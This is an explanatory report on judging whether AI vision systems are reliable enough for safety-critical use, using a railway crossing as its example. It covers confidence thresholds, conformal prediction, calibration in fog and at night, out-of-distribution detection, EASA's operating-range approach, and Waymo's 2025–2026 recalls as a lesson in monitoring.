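Gogulapati also chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee. On 1,000 separate labelled photographs, one threshold accepted 845 answers, of which 15 were wrong. The upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers was 4.04%, which met the target of 5%. This bound is of the same kind as the rule of three, but stricter because the experiment compared 315 combinations of scoring method, threshold and sample size. On the test photographs, the threshold accepted 84.8% of the answers, with an error rate of 2.06%. With only 250 labelled photographs,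 the best threshold that met the target accepted about 71%. These figures come from one training run by an independent researcher, and the guarantee holds only for photographs like the labelled ones.

At the crossing, handing over 1% of checks would give staff about three pictures a day, which seems manageable. But the accepted answers would have to be far more reliable than in this experiment. The railway's limit of 1 missed obstacle in 10,000 works out to 0.01 misses a year at one crossing. Since the system gives nearly 100,000 "clear" answers a year, no more than 1 in 10 million of them can be wrong. A table of grouped scores cannot confirm a score of 0.9999999, because almost every answer falls into the top group. The scores can help staff decide where to look, but they do not shorten the test. By the rule of three, the railway would still need 30 million accepted "clear" answers without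 a miss, which takes the same 300 crossing-years as before.

How well a handover works also depends on how accurately staff judge the cases they receive. Staff still miss two in ten obstacles in pictures taken in thick fog, so holding the train may be a better fallback than handing those pictures over.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee that holds even if the scores are not calibrated. The system gives a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the true label with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%.

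Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled pictures that were not used in training. For each picture, she subtracts the true label's score from 1, so a larger result means the network did worse. She sorts the results and takes the 95th smallest, which is 0.8. For new pictures, a label goes into the set if 1 minus its score is at most 0.8, which means its score must be at least 0.2. A picture scored "clear 0.95, obstacle 0.05" gets only the label "clear", and the train proceeds. A picture scored "clear 0.7, obstacle 0.3" gets both labels, so the railway hands it over.

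The 95% comes from treating the next picture as the hundredth. If it is of the same kind as the other 99, its result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee still holds for a poor network, but such a network produces more sets with both labels and so more handovers. The 95% is an average over all the samples of 99 pictures the engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can give a lower chance.

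The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 pictures was equally likely beforehand. If the engineer stages obstacles for half of her 99 pictures, the assumption fails, because in use only 1 check in 1,000 has an obstacle. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) keeps the natural mix of labels in its calibration images for this reason. The assumption also fails if she takes all 99 pictures in clear weather and the next one in fog.

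Even when the guarantee holds, it applies on average across all cases, not to each kind of case. A system that always reported "clear" would satisfy it, because the true label would be in 99.9% of its sets. The engineer can avoid this by calibrating on obstacles alone, so that "obstacle" is in the set for at least 95% of them. But lorries in daylight are only 4 of the 100 obstacles a year, so the system could leave "obstacle" out of the set for all four and still include it for 96% of obstacles. She could calibrate separately for lorries if she had enough pictures of them.

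In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) applied the method to real images taken from a train driver's viewpoint. They adjusted the height and width of the boxes that a detector drew around signals so that the boxes met a preset probability of success. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the same researchers added a variant that can limit other kinds of average loss. Adjusting the boxes does not help, however, when the detector misses a signal entirely.

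### What happens to the scores in fog

Suppose the crossing's camera gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.90 in clear weather and another 1,000 the same score in fog. In clear weather 900 are right, so the scores are calibrated. In fog only 700 are right, so the score exceeds the accuracy by 0.20. A threshold of 0.85 accepts all the answers in both cases, so accepted errors rise from 100 in clear weather to 300 in fog, and no extra cases are handed over.

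The overall calibration error may hide overconfidence in fog. Suppose that answers scored at 0.90 are right 90% of the time in clear weather but only about 70% of the time in fog. If a tenth of these answers come in fog, 88% are right overall, and the gap between score and accuracy is only 0.02. The assessor should therefore calculate calibration error separately for each condition she can name. A temperature fitted to clear-weather data would leave these scores unchanged, because they already match the accuracy there. A temperature fitted to fog data would lower them to about 0.70, too low for clear weather.

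In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that this was a general problem. They tested networks on photographs with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low under mild distortions, but the error increased considerably as the distortions became stronger. Ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks, did better, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

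Newer networks respond differently to distortion, but temperature scaling can still fail on them. Hekler and colleagues found that distorting images made networks more confident relative to their accuracy. For networks that started out too cautious, this partly offset their caution, so their calibration improved as the images got worse. Temperature scaling had already removed that caution before the images were distorted. For one such network, EVA, calibration error was 0.018 higher with temperature scaling than without it at the second-strongest level of distortion, and 0.034 higher at the strongest. The newer networks' advantage also disappeared when the researchers retrained networks on medical images of skin, where distortion worsened both calibration and accuracy.

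In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied calibration under shifts that arise in practice, such as a change of mammography scanner. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Models adapted from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles also improved calibration. For single models, adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for calibration helped most under shift. But this often worsened calibration on familiar images, and for ensembles it often worsened calibration under shift as well.

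A shift in the data can also put the confidence scores in the wrong order, which temperature scaling cannot correct. When *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested cancer detection on images from a different hospital system, the cases the classifier accepted were no longer reliably the easy ones. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains in its review of the theory that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about what has changed or the freedom to abstain.

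### Objects that get no score

For a detector, even good calibration in bad conditions can be misleading. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of them show the range of results:

| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night | People found, clear day | People found, night |
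|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

YOLO11m was slightly better calibrated at night than by day, although it detected a much smaller share of the people. Calibration error is calculated only from the objects a detector reports, so a missed pedestrian has no score. An operator who watched only the scores would see nothing wrong, and changing the threshold for handing over doubtful cases would not help, because there is no score to compare with it. The night scenes came from a different dataset, with a different camera and different places, so the change in light may not be the only cause of these differences.

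Fog reduced the detectors' overall accuracy by at most 3%, while darkness reduced it by 50% to 63%. The railway should not assume that its system will perform worst in the conditions people find hardest.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes similar results from two earlier studies. In one, a detector that was used on a new set of road scenes with its old thresholds erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air. Neither method guaranteed a miss rate in the new conditions. The assessor cannot infer the number of missed objects from the scores, and so needs to count them separately in each condition.

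### Models that state their confidence in words

Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, and a user can ask how confident they are. A developer with access to the model can also read the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared these two measures of confidence on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, after degrading the photographs as a phone camera might. One small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was right on 99% of the clean photographs and 22% of the darkest ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Its stated confidence was about 0.87 even on the darkest photographs.

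The word probabilities were much better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUC above 0.9 in most conditions. On the darkest photographs it fell to 0.62, which is close to useless. Temperature scaling raised the calibration error on those photographs from 0.65 to 0.76. The temperature had been fitted on clean photographs, where the model's scores were lower than its accuracy, so the fitted value of 0.5 pushed scores up. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

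A larger model can have the same problem on ordinary pictures. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images. Every answer had a confidence score of at least 0.9, but only 55.6% were right. A system that handed over answers scoring below 0.9 would therefore have caught none of the errors. According to the paper, part of this problem may come from how it calculated scores for very short answers.

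Neither result shows how the largest current models behave with images. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested leading models from six developers on research questions rather than image recognition. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 had a confidence of 80% or more. The models differed widely, so an assessor would have to test her chosen model on her own kind of images.

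### Alien errors with low and high scores

If the system reports a clear track with a confidence of 0.55 when a lorry is on it in daylight, the railway passes the picture to a member of staff, who sees the lorry at once. A low-confidence error that a human would not make is easier to correct than a human-like one, because the person checking the picture can see what the system missed.

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the system got 100 wrong, and the person got 50 of those right. Suppose a confidence threshold hands over 45 of these 50 alien errors and 35 of the 50 errors that the two share. If the person answers as before, the person corrects all 45 alien errors and none of the 35 shared ones. Requiring the system's errors to resemble the person's would have made these handovers less useful.

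The five alien errors above the threshold go uncorrected, and calibration does not prevent this. If 1,000 answers have a score of 0.99, good calibration means that about ten are wrong, and all ten may involve lorries in daylight. Confident errors can also be ones that a person would probably notice. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted a vision-language model's wrong answers by hand, counting scores above 0.4 as high, and found that most of the confident ones came from details that were absent from the picture or that the model had misperceived.

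The assessor should therefore list the confidence score of every alien error found in testing. If nearly all the scores are below the threshold, and stay there in fog, at night and with a new camera, the strangeness of the errors is only a minor objection to the system. If many are above it, raising the threshold to catch them may mean handing over most of the pictures. The railway would then need a safeguard that does not depend on the score, such as radar, a person who checks every picture, or a separate detector for unfamiliar images.

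## Detecting images outside the tested range

An out-of-distribution detector flags images unlike those used to train or test a vision system. It scores how unfamiliar each image is, and if the score passes a threshold, the railway sends the image to a person instead of acting on the system's answer. If such detectors worked well enough, they would weaken the best argument for requiring human-like errors. A person would judge the images of ghosts and overturned lorries, so an assessor would no longer have to assume that the system handles them as human sight does.

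Engineers usually add a detector to a finished network without retraining it, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors use the network's output. One flags any image whose top confidence score is low, which is the same as the handover threshold already described. Another, the energy score, uses the raw numbers from which the confidence scores are calculated. Raw numbers of 4 and 1 give a top confidence score of 0.95, and so do 14 and 11, because the confidence score depends only on the difference between them. The energy method raises *e* to the power of each raw number, adds the results and takes the logarithm, which gives 4.05 for the first pair and 14.05 for the second. A low result is treated as a sign that the image is unfamiliar, on the theory that an unfamiliar image gives the network little to respond to.

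Distance methods use the network's representation of the image. Suppose this is a list of only two numbers. Pictures of a clear track average 2 on the first and 5 on the second, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. A new picture has the values 4 and 6. The Mahalanobis distance divides each gap by the usual spread, then combines them:

√((2 ÷ 0.5)² + (1 ÷ 2)²) ≈ 4.0

A picture with the values 2 and 9 has a larger raw gap but a distance of only 2, because the second number varies a lot among ordinary pictures. The detector calculates the distance to the average for each label and uses the smallest. A related method, nearest neighbours, instead measures the distance to the most similar training images.

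Density models estimate how probable an image is, given the training images, and flag improbable ones. Reconstruction methods compress an image to its main features, rebuild it from them and flag images they rebuild poorly. Some detectors combine several of these ideas. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) introduces one such detector, PRISM, which collects representations from several stages of the network and finds the main directions in which they vary among training images. It then multiplies the distance within those directions by the size of the part of the representation they don't explain.

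### False alarms when unfamiliar images are rare

A detector's threshold determines how many unfamiliar images it catches and how many familiar ones it flags by mistake. To compare detectors, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it catches 95% of the unfamiliar images in a test, then measure the share of familiar images it flags, called the false-alarm rate at 95% detection.

Suppose 200 of the crossing's 100,000 images a year are unfamiliar, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

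| | Unfamiliar (200) | Familiar (99,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 190 | 4,990 |
| Detector stays silent | 10 | 94,810 |

Only 190 of the 5,180 alarms are real, or 3.7%, even though the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and flags only 5% of familiar ones. Familiar images are so common that the false alarms far outnumber the real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 190 ÷ 99,800, or about 0.2%.

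Whether this many false alarms is acceptable to the railway depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm sends a picture to a member of staff, 5,180 alarms a year means checking about 14 pictures a day, and each is 18 times as likely to be unfamiliar as a picture chosen at random. If each alarm stops a train, the detector causes nearly 5,000 needless delays a year. Staff may also stop looking carefully when 26 of every 27 alarms are false.

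Researchers use the label "FPR@95" for two different quantities, which matters to an assessor reading a supplier's figures. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the false-alarm rate defined above. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) uses it for the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar ones. At the crossing, a figure of 60% would mean 10 missed images and 59,880 false alarms a year under the first definition, but 120 missed images and 4,990 false alarms under the second.

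### Obvious and subtle differences

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that runs about 40 detection methods on the same images. Its largest test uses networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and shows them photographs of other things. Zhang and colleagues report the AUC, here for how well a detector ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

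| Detector | What it uses | AUC, subtly different images | AUC, obviously different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence score | Output | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | Output | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| ASH | Output, after pruning internal signals | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The obviously different images include close-ups of textures and photographs from a nature website. The subtly different ones include 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet that the network had not learned. The gap between the columns comes partly from how the researchers grouped the image sets. The classes were too many and too varied to sort the sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how hard they were for detectors to identify. In a test with small photographs in 100 classes, where they did sort by content, the top confidence score worked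 slightly better on the subtly different images than on the obviously different ones.

Newer results follow the same pattern. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector built on a vision-language model had an AUC of 0.97 on textures but 0.84 on NINCO, a hand-picked set of subtly different photographs. The simplest method, a threshold on the top confidence score, did almost as well on NINCO in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), reaching 0.82 with a different network, Swin-T. The best method in that paper's comparison had an error rate at the 95% setting of 15% on the nature photographs, 42% on NINCO and 70% on the 980 extra categories. If the crossing's detector raised false alarms at a rate of 15%, staff would receive about 15,000 a year.

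A detector that works well with one network can fail with another. ASH was the best detector in the table, but its average AUC on Swin-T was 0.45, worse than guessing. Changing the kind of image can also reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, RMDS, an adjusted version of the Mahalanobis method, easily beat the original on subtly different photographs. On a set of medical scans in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the original scored 93 out of 100 on subtly different scans and RMDS only 47, though both were almost perfect on obviously different ones.

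Even retraining the same network can weaken the detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how engineers had trained them. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level of the standard version, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. An update that makes a vision system more accurate may therefore make its warnings less reliable, so engineers have to retest the detector after an update.

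The test images need checking too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark in which one of the supposedly unfamiliar classes was in the training data. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.33 to 0.91.

### Two kinds of unfamiliarity

Most of these tests count an image as unfamiliar only if it shows a new kind of object, so a blurred photo or a drawing of a known object, such as a dog, counts as familiar. When Zhang and colleagues added such images to the familiar side of the ImageNet test, the AUC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points on unfamiliar images that differed only subtly from the familiar ones. For detection using the top confidence score, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The detectors flagged many of the altered images as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues consider this a mistake, since a person labelling dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something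 new.

For the railway, an alarm on a snowy picture of an ordinary van might not be a mistake. If nobody has tested the system in snow, the picture is outside the tested range and a handover is reasonable. But once the railway has tested the system in snow and found it reliable, the same alarm is a nuisance. The detector cannot distinguish these situations, because it compares the picture with the training images and has no record of what the assessor tested. The assessor therefore has to decide which changes should cause an alarm and measure the detector on each one separately.

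### Limits on what a detector can learn

Detection is difficult partly because the detector has to recognise unfamiliar images without having seen any. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible. They call detection learnable if a single method, given enough familiar images, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar images in an agreed set of possibilities.

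They prove that detection is not learnable when that set includes every possibility, because familiar and unfamiliar images may then overlap. It can remain unlearnable even when they never overlap. Suppose the crossing's training pictures show cars and vans but no lorries. Lorries may be a normal part of the traffic there that happened not to appear, or they may be new. The training pictures are identical in both cases, so the detector treats the first lorry the same way in both, and in one of them it is wrong. More pictures would show whether lorries are normal there, but the same question would remain for everything else that had not yet appeared.

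Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, including when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They object to building detectors on ordinary classifiers. A classifier trained on cats and dogs is not trained to distinguish either from an airplane, and may confidently call an airplane a cat if it shares the features that separate cats from dogs. Distance methods measure whether the network's representation of the image is unusual, and output methods measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from outside the training distribution.

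To demonstrate this, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis method had an AUC of 0.54. Output methods also fail in the opposite way, because a photograph that contains several objects makes the network unsure even though such photographs are common in its training data. The output methods had an AUC of only about 0.6 when separating these photographs from those of new kinds of object.

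Li and colleagues then estimated how well any detector could perform with a given representation. They trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. The classifier still could not fully separate the two groups. Even when it used the representation from the largest network they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, its AUC was more than 5 points below perfect.

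One proposed remedy is to train a network to give low confidence to a collection of odd images, but this reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than 10 percentage points. Another is to add a class for "anything else". When Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", it classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

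Li and colleagues show that density models, which do not depend on labels, have a different problem. In their example, each image is a single number. Familiar images are spread around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar images assigns −2 and +2 the same density, so a detector based on it must flag both or neither. But if the two kinds of image are equally common, +2 is about 7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. Flagging only +2 requires information about where the unfamiliar images lie, which more information about the familiar ones does not provide.

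### The defenders' replies

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detection works reasonably well in practice despite the impossibility results, and look for assumptions that would explain why. They agree that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images is not enough, and prove a stronger version of that result. If unfamiliar images can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, a detector is guaranteed to catch them all only if it flags everything except exact copies of the training images.

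Detection is easier if every unfamiliar image lies more than some fixed distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any image within that distance of a training image and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as training images accumulate. However, there is no general limit on how many training images it needs to make false alarms rare, unless the familiar images are confined to a region of known size.

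This helps to explain the benchmark results, since textures probably satisfy the assumption better than near relatives of the training classes do. It is less reassuring for the railway, because somebody has to choose the distance and show that real unfamiliar images satisfy it. The dog images that the network placed among the cats show that the assumption can fail in a network's representation even when any person could tell the animals apart.

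A more practical approach is to use better representations. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of images without labels, was consistently better at detecting unfamiliar images than a comparable network trained on ImageNet labels. Li and colleagues accept that such training generally helps. PRISM also uses information from earlier stages of the network, which may retain details that the final stage discards. Krumpl and colleagues report that it had the best average AUC across natural, medical and industrial images, using the same settings throughout.

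These replies are good reasons to use a detector for obvious surprises, such as a camera knocked sideways or a lens covered in mud. They do not justify relying on one to catch subtle surprises, and the railway cannot specify beforehand which kind it will meet.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not be a detector of errors. Suppose the crossing system gives 100 wrong answers in a year:

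| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images (99,800) | 99,720 | 80 |
| Unfamiliar images (200) | 180 | 20 |

A perfect detector would flag all 200 unfamiliar images and catch 20 of the 100 errors. The other 180 alarms would be for correct answers, such as "clear" for an image with a snowman beside the track. Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning here, because the system is wrong on 10% of unfamiliar images and only 0.08% of familiar ones. But familiar images are so much more common that they account for the other 80 errors.

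An ordinary image can also lead to a dangerous error. Once traffic hid the police officer from the Waymo car, the intersection looked like thousands of others. A detector that examined only that view would have found nothing unusual, because the danger came from a signal given a few seconds earlier.

The lorry in daylight could be a similar case. If the training images included plenty of lorries, the detector may classify the picture as familiar even though the system misses the lorry. An assessor should therefore run the detector on every alien error found in testing and count how many it flags. She should also ask the supplier for two AUCs, as Krumpl and colleagues calculate in their study of training methods, because the first alone does not show that the detector catches mistakes. The first measures how well the detector separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and the second measures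 how well it separates right answers from wrong ones on familiar images.

Deliberate attacks need separate tests here too, since Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can easily defeat existing detectors.

### Declared operating ranges in aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has made the most developed attempt to build these ideas into safety approval. Regulators have traditionally approved aircraft software if it meets written requirements that engineers can trace to particular parts of the program. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that this approach does not suit a system that learns its behaviour from data. EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", a body of evidence about how developers built and tested the learned part.

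That evidence depends on a declared range of conditions. Developers first describe how people will use the whole system and the conditions in which it will operate, called its operational domain. They then define an operational design domain for the learned part alone. At the crossing, the operational domain might include any weather in which trains run, but the operational design domain might be limited to daylight, visibility above 200 metres and a particular camera at a fixed height. The training and test images should cover the operational design domain, and the measured error rate then applies to it.

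A declared range protects people only if something detects when conditions fall outside it. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, treats out-of-distribution detection as part of the safety assessment and discusses it together with monitoring during operation, for a camera system that looks for other aircraft. At the crossing, a monitor could read a visibility meter, a light sensor and the camera's fault reports, and give the decision to staff whenever one was outside its limit. These checks don't rely on the network's representation, so they avoid Li and colleagues' objection. They can also produce far fewer false alarms than a detector that judges the whole image. An image-based detector could run alongside them to look for unusual conditions that the sensors don't measure.

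EASA published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares the industry for rules on AI that assists or collaborates with people. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A system that acts without supervision, like a robotaxi, would go beyond the levels of assistance and collaboration.

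The declared range is still hard to translate into something engineers can test. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network. For example, a meteorologist knows what "visibility above 200 metres" means, but the network receives pixels, so someone has to establish which images that phrase covers and whether the training set contains enough of them.

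Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as calling systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. A monitor does not meet that objection, because it limits where a system operates without revealing how it works. But asking for systems that people can understand is different from asking for human-like errors.

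The more serious weakness for the assessor is that a declared range covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. The lorry was on the track in daylight and clear air, in front of the approved camera, so every meter would have read normal. The railway could exclude stationary lorries from the range after the first miss, but a monitor could enforce that limit only by recognising a stationary lorry, which the vision system had failed to do.

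## Monitoring a system in use

The railway might not learn that its system overlooks lorries in daylight until the system is in use. An assessor who approves the system therefore needs to know how staff would notice the first miss and how many more the railway would allow before acting.

### What monitoring has to do

Monitoring has to record failures that hurt nobody. If the crossing system reports "clear" while a lorry is on the track, and the lorry drives off before the next train, the miss won't appear in any accident report. Checking pictures at random would rarely find it either. If there were one such miss among 100,000 checks a year, someone who reviewed 1,000 random pictures would have a 1% chance of seeing it. The railway would do better to look for disagreements, for instance between the camera and a radar, or between the system's output and train drivers' reports.

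Somebody then has to check the records for patterns, such as three misses that all involve lorries. Until engineers understand the cause, the railway has to restrict the system's use, perhaps by putting staff back on watch while the quarry is open. Even with perfect records, the railway could lift the restriction too early, so it first checks the engineers' fix on new cases.

Waymo's driverless cars are a good case study because each recall filing gives a dated account of what the company knew and did. Waymo writes these filings itself, so records from other sources are a useful check on them.

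### The crash record

Waymo had about 3 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles to June 2026, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 predicted by the benchmark for average human drivers. Chance cannot explain the gap, even though the count is small. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, and even 8.8 would be 85% fewer than 58.

Waymo calculates the human benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and estimated total mileage in the areas where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

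Police never hear about some crashes. For crashes with any injury, Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human benchmark to match, so that 68 reported crashes count as 100. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the company would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, instead of 82% fewer. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison is available. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night, and the cities it covers get little snow. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. The average also does not show how much the results vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

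Some outside criticism relies on crash counts that don't account for miles driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), an article for truck drivers, reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026. Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service, so this count doesn't show whether its vehicles crash more often per mile than others. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

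A stronger criticism is that an average driver is too low a standard, and Britain's transport department also makes it. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, says in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving vehicles should meet "a higher standard". Waymo judges separately whether its cars are safe enough, before it releases new software, and does not claim that the comparison proves they are.

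### Five recalls in a year

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls for faults in how its cars behaved:

| Recall | Vehicles | First known event | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | Software update, 5–17 November | Most of the incidents known to NHTSA came after the update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drove, same day | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May |
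| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits, after a review that began on 20 April | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | October or early November 2026 | Limits on freeway driving, 6 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | Software updates, mid-September to 6 November | Waymo has identified no other collision from this fault |

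A software release on 20 August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault. It changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. According to the filing with NHTSA, a car that had stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's monitoring picked up a case on 22 September that engineers later recognised as the first. They found the cause in October, while investigating why such events had become more frequent. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) shows that media reports led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October.

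Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, but the passes continued. The Austin school district counted 19 in all, according to Michigan Public (2025), including one "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle". BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo told the district it had issued a fix. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

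Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that when NHTSA opened its inquiry into the update in November 2026, Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations can undercount passes, since the first pass Waymo recorded did not lead to one.

The freeway problem also recurred after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service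 on 25 June. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 5 November, three drove into a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Waymo narrowed its freeway operations that day to keep its cars away from closures. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports.

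California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November and covered testing as well as passenger rides. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane fault.

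### Seeing the water and driving on

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The failure was in the decision about what to do, though it is easy to mistake for a failure of vision.

The school-bus failures were similar, since the cars had slowed or stopped for the bus before moving off. The collision at the police-controlled intersection was similar too, since the car obeyed the officer's signal until traffic hid the officer. In Phoenix, however, the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. The filing leaves open whether the seven cars of 18 May failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or did both.

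Assessors therefore need to test what the whole car does, because they would miss most of these failures if they tested only how the cars label images. If Waymo had given the car in the flood a vision system whose errors exactly matched people's, but had left the decision software unchanged, the car would still have driven into the water. A well-calibrated confidence score would not have helped either, because the label "flood" was correct.

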